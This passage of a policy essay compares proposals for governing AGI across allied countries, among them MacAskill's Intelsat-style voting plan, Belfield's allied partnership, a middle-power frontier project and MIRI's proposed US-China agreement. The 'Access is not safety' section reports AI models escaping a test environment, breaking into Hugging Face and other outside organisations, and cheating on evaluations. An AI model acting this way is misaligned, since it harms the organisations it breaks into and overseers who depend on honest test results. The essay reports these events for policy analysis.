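| All except companies, which hold 22 points | 78 | 66.7% |
| All except companies with 12 points and the countries in good standing | 78 | 66.7% |
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% |

Once companies own 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself. The 10% held by countries in good standing may carry no votes, because a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment and those countries would have invested nothing. If so, companies would need to buy only 12 points, and the United States would start out above two thirds, before anyone had bought any of the 23. From then on, only the founders' count would restrain it.

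The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix requires a two-thirds share of the votes for major decisions but omits the requirement for agreement among founders. This is probably an oversight, since the main text states the rule twice, but it would be a serious one. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so under the draft wording the United States could rewrite the whole arrangement without the support of any ally if it held two thirds of the votes. It would help to put the founders' rule into the treaty and to measure the two thirds against all 100 points, whether or not their owners can vote.

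### What four founders could refuse

The major decisions listed in the draft include choosing the company, setting limits on the "model spec" (the document that sets out how the AI should behave), deploying a model, releasing its weights and transferring intellectual property to private firms. Members would also need a supermajority to turn away an applicant, to decide whether a country is in good standing, and to enforce the project's agreements. On MacAskill's version of the rule, four founders could refuse any of these, which is full consent on the five-level scale and more than the NPG gives anyone.

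The rule on the model spec may be the most valuable. MacAskill wants the spec's limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Governments could agree on such limits in writing before a crisis, rather than rushing a decision during one. An American president who wanted a personally loyal system would then need five foreign governments to agree.

But an allied veto can only block decisions, so it would not have helped much in June 2026, when allies wanted models back. The list covers when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. A lawyer might argue that withdrawal counts as a deployment decision or as enforcement, but if it is ordinary business, Washington decides. Allies with 48% of the votes could not force the release of a model the United States wanted to hold back.

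The list also omits starting or pausing a training run. MacAskill favors a single project mainly because it could slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A separate clause requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy (rules on which safeguards must be in place before a model gets more capable), which members would adopt by supermajority. Applying the policy would presumably take only an ordinary majority, which the United States has. It is also unclear whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project to speed up research, which is where an intelligence explosion would happen.

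### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system together with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the decision to the space race, the contest with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and the fear that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. Allies had not pressed for a joint system, and Washington committed to one before consulting them, though it did need other countries to allow ground stations on their soil and to reserve radio frequencies.

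Negotiations took two years. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, launched the first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

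The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the American quota as 61.0%. (Forethought's history has 60.1%, apparently a slip.) Britain came next with 8.4%, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Governments based these figures on estimates of international telephone traffic. New members diluted everyone's share, but together they could not hold more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below about half.

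Most matters needed a simple majority. For fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, the United States needed 12.5 points from other members. Japan, Canada and Australia had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement on some of these matters fell to 8.5. On those matters, Europe could delay a decision but could not block it for good if Japan, Canada and Australia sided with the United States.

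MacAskill's two-thirds vote works in nearly the same way. Under Intelsat's rule, allies needed more than 26.5 of their 39 points, or 68%, to block a listed decision. Under the AGI plan, they would need more than 33.3 of their 48, or 69%. The plan's main addition is therefore the count of founders, which lets a minority of the smaller members block a decision. The plan has no equivalent of the 60-day rule, so an allied refusal would be stronger and deadlock more likely.

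The allies accepted an American majority in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The parties aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970 but missed the date by three years. The interim terms, including the American majority, stayed in effect until then, so the delay suited the Americans. MacAskill's draft has a similar clause, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

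The permanent terms took effect in February 1973 and ended the United States' dominance of INTELSAT. Under the 1971 agreement, no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. A decision of substance needed either four board members with two thirds of the votes or the agreement of all members but three, whatever their shares. With 40%, the United States could still block the first route, but it needed three other members to block the second, so it had lost its veto. Comsat's contract to manage the system was also due to end six years after the agreement came into force.

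By 1996 the American share, held by Comsat, had fallen much further, to 19%, according to the US audit office, GAO, though it was still the largest single stake. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had been taking Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed much of Washington's political reason for supporting the organisation. The members privatised it in 2001.

This history is encouraging for allies in one respect, because the United States signed a deal it expected to weaken its position and then honoured it. But everybody in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe gained by waiting. The American lead in AGI might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that Washington would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

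The Intelsat agreement's clause on technology is less encouraging. Members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but the clause excluded everything to do with launchers, and a rocket that lifts a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. The armed forces built their own classified systems. Intelsat's members could share the commercial technology and keep the dangerous part separate. That separation is much harder with AGI, because the model that answers customers' questions may also be able to break into a foreign ministry's computers.

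### Belfield's partnership: allied money and American decisions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. Its last and largest proposal is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", in which the American government, democratic allies including Taiwan, and the big Western chip and AI companies would share the cost of training frontier models, possibly up to AGI.

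Belfield rejects CERN as a model because frontier AI has far more military uses than particle physics. He prefers the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin led the work, and allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands joined in tiers. Countries that paid more were placed in higher tiers, which gave them more technology and earlier delivery of the aircraft. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

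The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large computing cluster and train one model. If this worked, they would fund the next cluster and gradually bring the private projects into the partnership. Belfield would not ban independent training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it, so that other developers would fall a generation behind. Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy of the weights under monitoring. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection.

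He is much more cautious than MacAskill about decision-making. He considers consensus, one vote per country, and the International Monetary Fund's system, which gives larger contributors more votes. He thinks all of them risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to decide and the other participants to be "notified or consulted". Allies would still have voice and exit, terms he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. They could agree on conditions before joining, object along the way and pull out if unhappy.

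The strength of an ally's threat to leave depends on what it would take with it. Early on, a departing government could withhold its next payment, and a chip-producing country might withhold chips, which matter more. The threat weakens once the cluster is running. Belfield puts the clusters inside the United States, where the American national security community would guard them, so a country that left would lose its access while the machines kept running. On the five-level scale, the partnership offers access, information and consultation, with joint planning if members insist on it. An ally could invest billions and still have no formal power to stop a release.

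### The Multinational AGI Consortium

The boldest proposal of 2023 was *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which called for a single secure facility for the whole world that alone could lawfully develop advanced AI. States that signed the treaty would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above 10^24 FLOP outside the facility. That limit was very low, since Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring, took 20 times as much compute. MacAskill's limit is 1,000 times higher than MAGIC's.

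MAGIC would have been open to any country, not only allies. The United States and China might champion it together, and it might be based somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would stop if they could not. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule or veto, so it is hard to say what a member could have refused. They also deliberately set political feasibility aside. They concede that openness conflicts with security, and suggest letting many states join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have had no direct view of the work they had given up their own projects for. *Taking control* (2023), a second paper from the same month, promised "democratic oversight" and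 said that work could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. The passage did not specify how many leaders, or what would happen if they disagreed.

| Project | Who could join | Who would decide | What an ally could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | Nine founders, then any country or very large company | The US on ordinary matters; two thirds of votes and of founders on major ones | Any major decision, if four of the eight other founders agree |
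| Belfield's partnership, 2024 | US allies and Western companies | The US government, after notifying or consulting | Nothing within the project, but it could leave |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Every country | Not stated | Not stated |

### Why allies should have votes

The best argument for shared control is that it makes it harder for one government or one person to take over. MacAskill thinks that whoever controls superintelligence might be able to establish a world dictatorship. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to do this than any single democracy, for two reasons. Each member fears that the others will dominate it, so it demands checks before it joins. And because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

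The second reason holds up well under the founders' voting rule. If one of the nine founders fell under authoritarian rule, the other eight could outvote it, and if that founder were the United States, they could at least refuse its major proposals. The weakness is that someone attempting a takeover might ignore the vote. MacAskill would therefore give the founders physical means of resistance, with kill switches in the data centres and encrypted pieces of the weights held by each founder.

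Belfield's argument is less dramatic and perhaps more persuasive to an American official. The Manhattan Project hid its budget from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president, and the public never debated whether to race for the atomic bomb. Officials in a joint project would have to explain their plans to several governments, which would make it harder for a single overconfident leader to take a very risky decision. Rivals might also worry less. China could reasonably fear that one president would secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI, but persuading half a dozen allied governments to join such a plan without a leak would be much harder.

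Another argument for a joint project is legitimacy, which Belfield defines as a process that people widely accept as fair. A company or a single country that built AGI would be making choices for billions of people who had no part in them. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, with little measurement behind them, and he says the field has no consensus. Nine rich countries are still a small part of the world, and MacAskill calls his own list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most people. He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

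A joint project could also spread the cost of AGI over several governments' budgets. In 2024 Belfield expected the cost of a frontier training run to rise within a decade from $10–100 million to $10–100 billion, with the cluster costing about ten times as much as the run. MacAskill projects that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by 2030. The governments could also promise chipmakers large orders years ahead and speed up permits for power plants.

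MacAskill wants the money mainly to put the project far enough ahead of its rivals that it could stop for a few months at a dangerous point. The much larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in return for more control over when to stop. He is betting that the project would actually use its lead to go slowly. Pausing is not on his list of major decisions, so the allies might pay for the lead and then be unable to insist on a pause.

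### Bureaucracy, leaks and American interests

Others would leave the final say with Washington because they worry that shared control would slow decisions. MacAskill and Belfield share that worry, and MacAskill adds that bureaucracy could make the project mishandle a dangerous model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) replies that most of the benefit requires allied influence over only a few decisions, and that the United States can run everything else. Intelsat's record partly supports this. It put satellites over every continent within five years, and its committee reached most decisions unanimously despite its elaborate voting rules.

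But Intelsat's members were choosing satellites and approving budgets. It would be much harder to reach consensus on whether to deploy a model that might help someone design a bioweapon, with a rival a few months behind. The 60-day rule might therefore be worth copying, but in a different form, because letting a deadline weaken the allies' veto would benefit whoever waited. A deadline for allies to give their reasons would limit their power less.

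MacAskill and Belfield also worry that more partners would mean more leaks. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important source inside the Manhattan Project, and points out that several of the other atomic spies were American. He would keep the clusters in the United States under American security. MacAskill accepts more risk, because he would put half of his project's computing capacity in other founding countries.

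Forethought responds by proposing a small founding group and strict security rules. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter adds that countries inside the project would have less reason to build, and perhaps publish, their own frontier models. That is a fair point about the spread of AI in general, but it matters less for the secrecy of the project's own model, which would be the one most worth stealing.

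A joint project would need the United States to want it. MacAskill says his plan would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls. The United States would share costs with its partners, be first in line for chips, and recruit foreign researchers who might refuse to help build an AGI that only Washington controlled. Some American researchers might also prefer an international project to a purely government one. Allies could also make threats, such as withholding chip-making equipment.

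MacAskill argues that if American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is a large part of a joint project's appeal. If they expect an intelligence explosion, he thinks they would offer much more for allied cooperation, and that allies would press much harder. He considers a joint project more likely in the second case, but thinks the first case, or something close to it, is the more likely one. It seems at least as plausible that leaders who expected an explosion would be the least willing to give four smaller countries a veto over it. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill partly concedes this about the physical controls. He writes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" kill switches in allied hands, and offers a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the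 chips and can destroy only its own.

He has also become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it down. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people want. Either would weaken the case for putting all frontier development into one project, which has its own dangers. The project would be a monopoly even if several governments oversaw it, and private companies competing under good regulation might spread power more widely.

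*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in an AGI developer, which would work within rules set by its home government. Its supporters argue that this is more practical than a new Intelsat, especially if AGI is only a few years away, because it could start without a new treaty organisation. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on the profits and perhaps some influence over the company. If the company were American, though, the Commerce Department could still order it to stop serving them.

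## The case against relying on an American project

Under nearly all of these plans, Washington could still stop an ally from using an American model. Some writers conclude that middle powers should build their own frontier AI instead of seeking a role alongside the United States. Others object to the alliance itself because they think a group of democracies cannot contain global dangers, and some of them fear that it would speed up a race with China.

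### What a rival would cost

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates the cost of building one. Anton Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the essay within days of the June export order that took Fable 5 offline. He notes that the order had little to do with allies. American officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they worked quickly, so the rest of the world lost the model as "mere collateral damage".

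Leicht's case for building assumes that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else, and that the US government is too volatile for any ally to rely on. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model at almost any cost. Leicht considers himself a sceptic, but by June 2026 he thought the evidence for both assumptions was growing. He says readers can take the essay as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan would never work.

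He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they would forfeit by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
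| Renting and taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht warns that his chip figures might be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident about the order of magnitude. He assumes the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab now plans to install. A developer needs computing power for much more than the final training run, including thousands of experiments and its own coding agents.

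No middle power could pay for this alone, and Leicht expects Washington to pressure any that tried. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would do so reliably while they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also draw members away one at a time, for example by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. To discourage this, members would commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance and could not take it back if they left.

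The project would still have to buy its chips from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington could ban the sale. Under Leicht's proposed "coercion shield", members would respond to a cutoff by withholding things the American chip industry needs, above all the Dutch-made machines that print the most advanced chips. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby the White House on the project's behalf, but admits this is very risky. The shield would also use up leverage that allies could apply elsewhere, such as in Forethought's plan for middle powers to trade chips for access.

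Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. This is probably the weakest estimate in the essay, since he also notes that xAI was renting its computers to Anthropic and that Meta's AI lab was in turmoil, although both companies had plenty of money and chips. He predicts that no government will take the plan on, and for now prefers deals on access.

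### Pooling what middle powers already have

Seven months earlier, 29 researchers and policy specialists had been more hopeful, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), they argue that middle powers can "feasibly" build competitive frontier models if they pool computers, researchers and data. They think every middle power must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the owners of those systems can cut off its access, copy its data or raise the price. If it doesn't adopt them, it falls behind economically and militarily.

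The case for pooling rests on the fixed cost of training a model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article about the same memo, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so ten countries can share that cost and print their own copies at home. A government could run the joint model on its own computers, and nobody abroad could switch it off.

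The memo's text gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Its chart uses H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, and shows 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for "G7 minus US". The 5% and the 79,000 describe different groups, since the G7 without the United States includes Japan, Canada and Britain but only three of the EU's 27 members. On either measure, the middle powers are far behind.

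In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion and $3 billion in 2025. Leicht's total is about 24 times the cost of that 2028 cluster. Most of the difference arises because the memo's figures cover one run and one cluster, whereas a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. The memo also leaves staff out of the cost of a run. According to its notes, Amodei expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the memo's projection for that year. Leicht's budget looks like the better guide to what staying at the frontier would cost.

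The claim about talent is also weaker than it sounds. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That includes people born elsewhere who now work in California, many of whom would need a very good reason to move. Leicht allows for this by proposing pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars for senior researchers.

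Leicht also disagrees with Abecassis and colleagues about what a partial success would be worth. In their memo, they call the investment "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that fell short would train engineers, build data centres and help governments use AI. Leicht thinks a project that ended up a few months behind would solve nothing, because second-best models wouldn't protect anyone if Washington locked away the best ones, and if it didn't, countries could buy American models and save the money. Abecassis and colleagues partly agree, writing that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce dependency and weakness.

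Leicht's argument seems too strong, because a government that lost access to an American model overnight would much rather have a slightly worse one than none. But $500 billion is far too much to pay for a backup, and open models that anyone can download already provide something similar for ordinary work.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, think the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Even if progress is fast and the gap is large, they suggest that the best option for some countries may be to hold an indispensable place in the supply chain rather than build their own model.

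### What Europe is building

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a non-profit research lab. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Initial funding is over €1 billion and work is due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

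That is well under 1% of Leicht's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that eight large European companies pledged at the same Paris meeting to work on joint AI projects, and that Macron said Europeans had "no other choice". EFAI may well do good research, but at this size it cannot give its members a substitute for the leading American models. Leicht had complained in June that the Commission habitually waters down ambitious ideas, citing its frontier AI initiative as one example.

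The EU is also planning "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them to deliver more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That date looks too early, because the EU opened its call for seven only in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The think tank interface doubts that Europe has enough customers for these centres, because its only leading AI lab is Mistral, in France. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that Europe imports its AI chips and that its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

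### Can many small sites do the work of a big one?

According to *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), Europe had about 123,000 H100 equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026, about 9% of the American total of about 1.4 million. If every confirmed and likely project goes ahead, Europe will have about 3.2 million by 2030, about 16% of an American total of at least 19.4 million. Leicht's 3 million Blackwell chips would provide perhaps twice as much computing power as Europe's entire 2030 capacity, because each does the work of more than two H100s.

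The shortage is worse because Europe's chips are scattered across clusters that are each too small for a frontier training run. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in mid-2025, enough for about 80,000 households, and might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Few European sites could get that much power quickly.

The usual reply is that training can be distributed across several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and share results after every small step, so they need very fast connections and are kept close together. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before merging its changes with those of the other sites, so a slower long-distance link is enough. Several AI companies already spread a single training run over more than one data centre.

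Andersson Lipcsey and Negele find that distributed training would help Europe with power and politics. Power companies are more willing to supply several modest sites than one enormous one, and the sites can apply for connections in different countries at the same time. More governments would also get a data centre, which gives them a reason to support the project. But distributed training adds no chips, and it doesn't narrow the gap with American companies because they can use it too. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. Using every European chip on one training run would also leave none for the hospitals, universities and companies that now depend on them.

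### The French precedent

France once faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle shared the European doubts about American protection, and France tested its own bomb in February 1960. In January 1963 he turned down American Polaris missiles, which Britain had agreed to buy a month earlier. In 1966, the year the alliance created the NPG, France left NATO's integrated military command. France rejoined the command in 2009 but still stays out of the NPG.

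French nuclear independence was never complete. The United States sold France the tanker aircraft that refuelled its nuclear bombers. In the mid-1960s it refused to export some of the powerful computers that French weapons scientists wanted, an early version of the chip ban that worries Leicht. The refusal at most delayed the French, who tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

This history is encouraging for anyone who wants an independent European AI, but it is easier to have enough nuclear weapons than to have good enough AI. France never tried to match the American or Soviet arsenal. It needed only to be able to destroy enough cities to deter an attack, and a warhead that could do this in 1970 could still do it ten years later. AI models become outdated much faster. If a country needs a model to defend its networks against attackers using the newest systems, a two-year-old model may be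 nearly useless, and the country has to keep paying to catch up.

Allies could build their own frontier AI and still join an American planning group. Britain had its own nuclear weapons and a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group from the start. France could have done the same, but stayed out because it did not want other governments discussing its forces or limiting its freedom to decide. The AI planning group's members might get a better hearing in Washington if they had a European AI lab as an alternative.

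### Access is not safety

An ally with perfect access to American models would still have no influence over how American companies train them. This is the main argument for a multinational project in *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post for Uppsala University by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. Hatz also co-wrote the November 2025 memo, and Andersson Lipcsey co-wrote the RAND report, so the three publications are not independent.

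The case begins with the loss of access in June. The export order came ten days after Anthropic first opened its Glasswing programme to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO.

Their second worry came in July, when some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and they were looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then checked its past tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had made mistakes in setting up the tests, but the independent evaluator METR had already reported in June that one of the same OpenAI models cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably.

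Britain's AI Security Institute also saw alarming behaviour from Mythos 5, the model Europe was keen to get back. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the institute said this was the first time that risks of autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. They argue that developers must prevent such behaviour during training and testing, by rewarding honesty and not reinforcing bad behaviour. Countries that only buy the finished model leave decisions about training and testing to others.

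Buying a model gives a country no say over its training, but a European project would solve only part of the problem. Its members would control how their own model behaved, while OpenAI and Anthropic would go on training theirs as before. A well-behaved European model would not have made Hugging Face any safer, except perhaps by helping to defend it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. A project that started years behind, with fewer chips and impatient finance ministers, would also be under pressure to cut corners. Leicht's budget has no separate line for safety research.

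If the aim is to change how the leading companies train their models, influence in Washington or over the companies would be more direct. Regulators already have some of this influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries and blocs that have no frontier developer but whose markets give them some control over how companies deploy models and what companies must prove about those models.

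### Dangers that ignore the alliance

Other critics would object even if Washington gave its allies everything they asked for. Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute argued against Amodei's coalition of democracies on 13 June 2026, a day after the export order. He argued that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model, or an AI system that escaped human control, would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

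Ryan thinks that any system for managing such risks needs verification and legitimacy, and that a closed coalition can provide little of either. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, which may be in a country the coalition excludes. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. Poor countries are among the most exposed because their hospitals are weak and their computer systems are poorly protected, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

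Nuclear history supports Ryan's point that rivals can build institutions together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections covered enemies as well as friends. But, as Ryan notes, an attempt to add inspections to the treaty banning biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after years of work. AI may be closer to biology than to nuclear technology, because it is hard to see from outside what a laboratory or a data centre is doing. Ryan therefore proposes to start designing verification early, through a process at the UN General Assembly, and eventually to let a body broader than any one coalition certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

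The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues that a coalition would start a race, a claim the article does not make. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject the strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite Amodei's 2024 essay as an example. They think developers will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner of such a race could be destroyed by its own system. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Amodei's own comparison of a nation without powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines shows how a race could start, because a Chinese official who believed it would be unlikely to slow down.

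### An agreement with China

MIRI proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It would work as follows:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The 2023 MAGIC proposal had the same limit, and existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
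- Anyone with computing power worth more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips.
- Governments would restrict research that makes AI more capable, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

The ban on research is meant to stop better methods from weakening the limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing power when the agreement began.

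The agreement would give middle powers little say. An executive council of the United States and China would govern it at first. The council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but a smaller council could act faster. Japan or Germany might be safer under this agreement than in a race, but they would have less influence over AI than NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gives its members over nuclear policy, unless Washington consulted them separately.

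Supporters of a coalition can reply that it is at least possible to start one. Democracies already trust one another enough to share intelligence, and Amodei thinks the coalition would leave them best placed to contain and outcompete repressive regimes even if some countries never joined. MIRI's proposal, by contrast, needs agreement between the two governments with the most reason to suspect each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later.

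Amodei offers much less on trust. His essay does not explain how the coalition and China could check on each other, beyond the hope that staying outside would become too great a disadvantage. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. A response from Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published in Shanghai on 15 June, discusses the essay together with the American export order that came a day after it. Observers in China must have found it hard to separate the coalition's promise of shared benefits from the controls.

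MIRI's own answer is that enemies cooperate when something frightens them enough. *The Coalition* (2025) gives examples including the Soviet Union and the Western Allies in the Second World War, and China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI distinguishes these coalitions, which formed to defeat a threat, from NATO, which exists to deter an attack. It acknowledges that superintelligence may not look like a clear or external enemy. In most of its examples, an invading army had already arrived, and nobody can count on such a clear warning from AI.

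The two approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. MIRI would enforce its agreement with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which are also Amodei's main tools. The agreement also depends on knowing where the chips are, and a coalition that had learned to track chips among its own members would already have some of that information. Ryan accepts coordination among democracies as a beginning.

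### If a planning group worked

If Washington set up an AI planning group and for several years brought important decisions to its allies in advance, changed some of them on their advice and never cut off a member without a hearing, Leicht would have to give up the premise that no ally can rely on American AI, and with it most of the reason to spend $500 billion. Abecassis and colleagues would have to concede that a country can depend on foreign models without being exposed to arbitrary treatment. They could still want a European lab for its bargaining power and economic benefits, or as insurance against the next president, which is roughly why France has kept its nuclear weapons.

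Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's objection would stand if the group discussed only release and access, not training. If allied experts could see training plans and get the companies to change them, joining the group would do more for safety than building a separate European model, because it would affect the systems that most people use.

Ryan would have to accept that a small group can reduce worldwide risks before other countries join, because if its members stopped a dangerous model in California, people in Africa would be safe from it too. MIRI would have to accept that allies can slow an American project without China signing on, though it could fairly answer that China would then catch up. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

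The nuclear record suggests that a planning group need not prevent a deal with the rival. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, fifteen months after the NPG first met. Moscow had objected strongly to the Multilateral Force because it would have brought West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons. The treaty became easier to negotiate once Washington dropped that plan and offered West Germany a place in the NPG instead. China might likewise accept a modest AI planning group more readily than a joint project in which a dozen American allies shared the model weights.

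## Does consultation without a veto change what the leading power does?

For more than sixty years the United States has promised to consult its NATO allies about nuclear weapons without giving them a veto. Allies have changed American policy a few times, mostly on questions decided slowly, such as doctrine and the stationing of missiles. They have had very little influence when a president acted in a hurry or in private. Much of the evidence comes from declassified American, British and NATO papers, few of which cover the years after about 1985.

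### The Athens pledge

In May 1961 Washington invited the allies to suggest how NATO might share control of its nuclear weapons. Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, came back with two ideas, weighted voting or a small group of states that would decide for everyone, and the United States turned down both. The ministers who met at Athens in May 1962 settled for guidelines on consultation. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, describes the cases they covered:

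- If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the allies accepted that there would be hardly any chance to consult.
- If it launched a large conventional attack, they expected consultation to take place.
- If it did something more limited that conventional forces could not hold back, NATO's council would discuss any use of nuclear weapons beforehand.

Washington also agreed to consult the council about nuclear use anywhere in the world. All these commitments depended on "time and circumstances permitting", and a US Senate report concluded in 1985 that those words made consultation optional. The guidelines also set out no procedure. Two months after Athens, General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that nobody had ever officially defined how the council would reach a decision.

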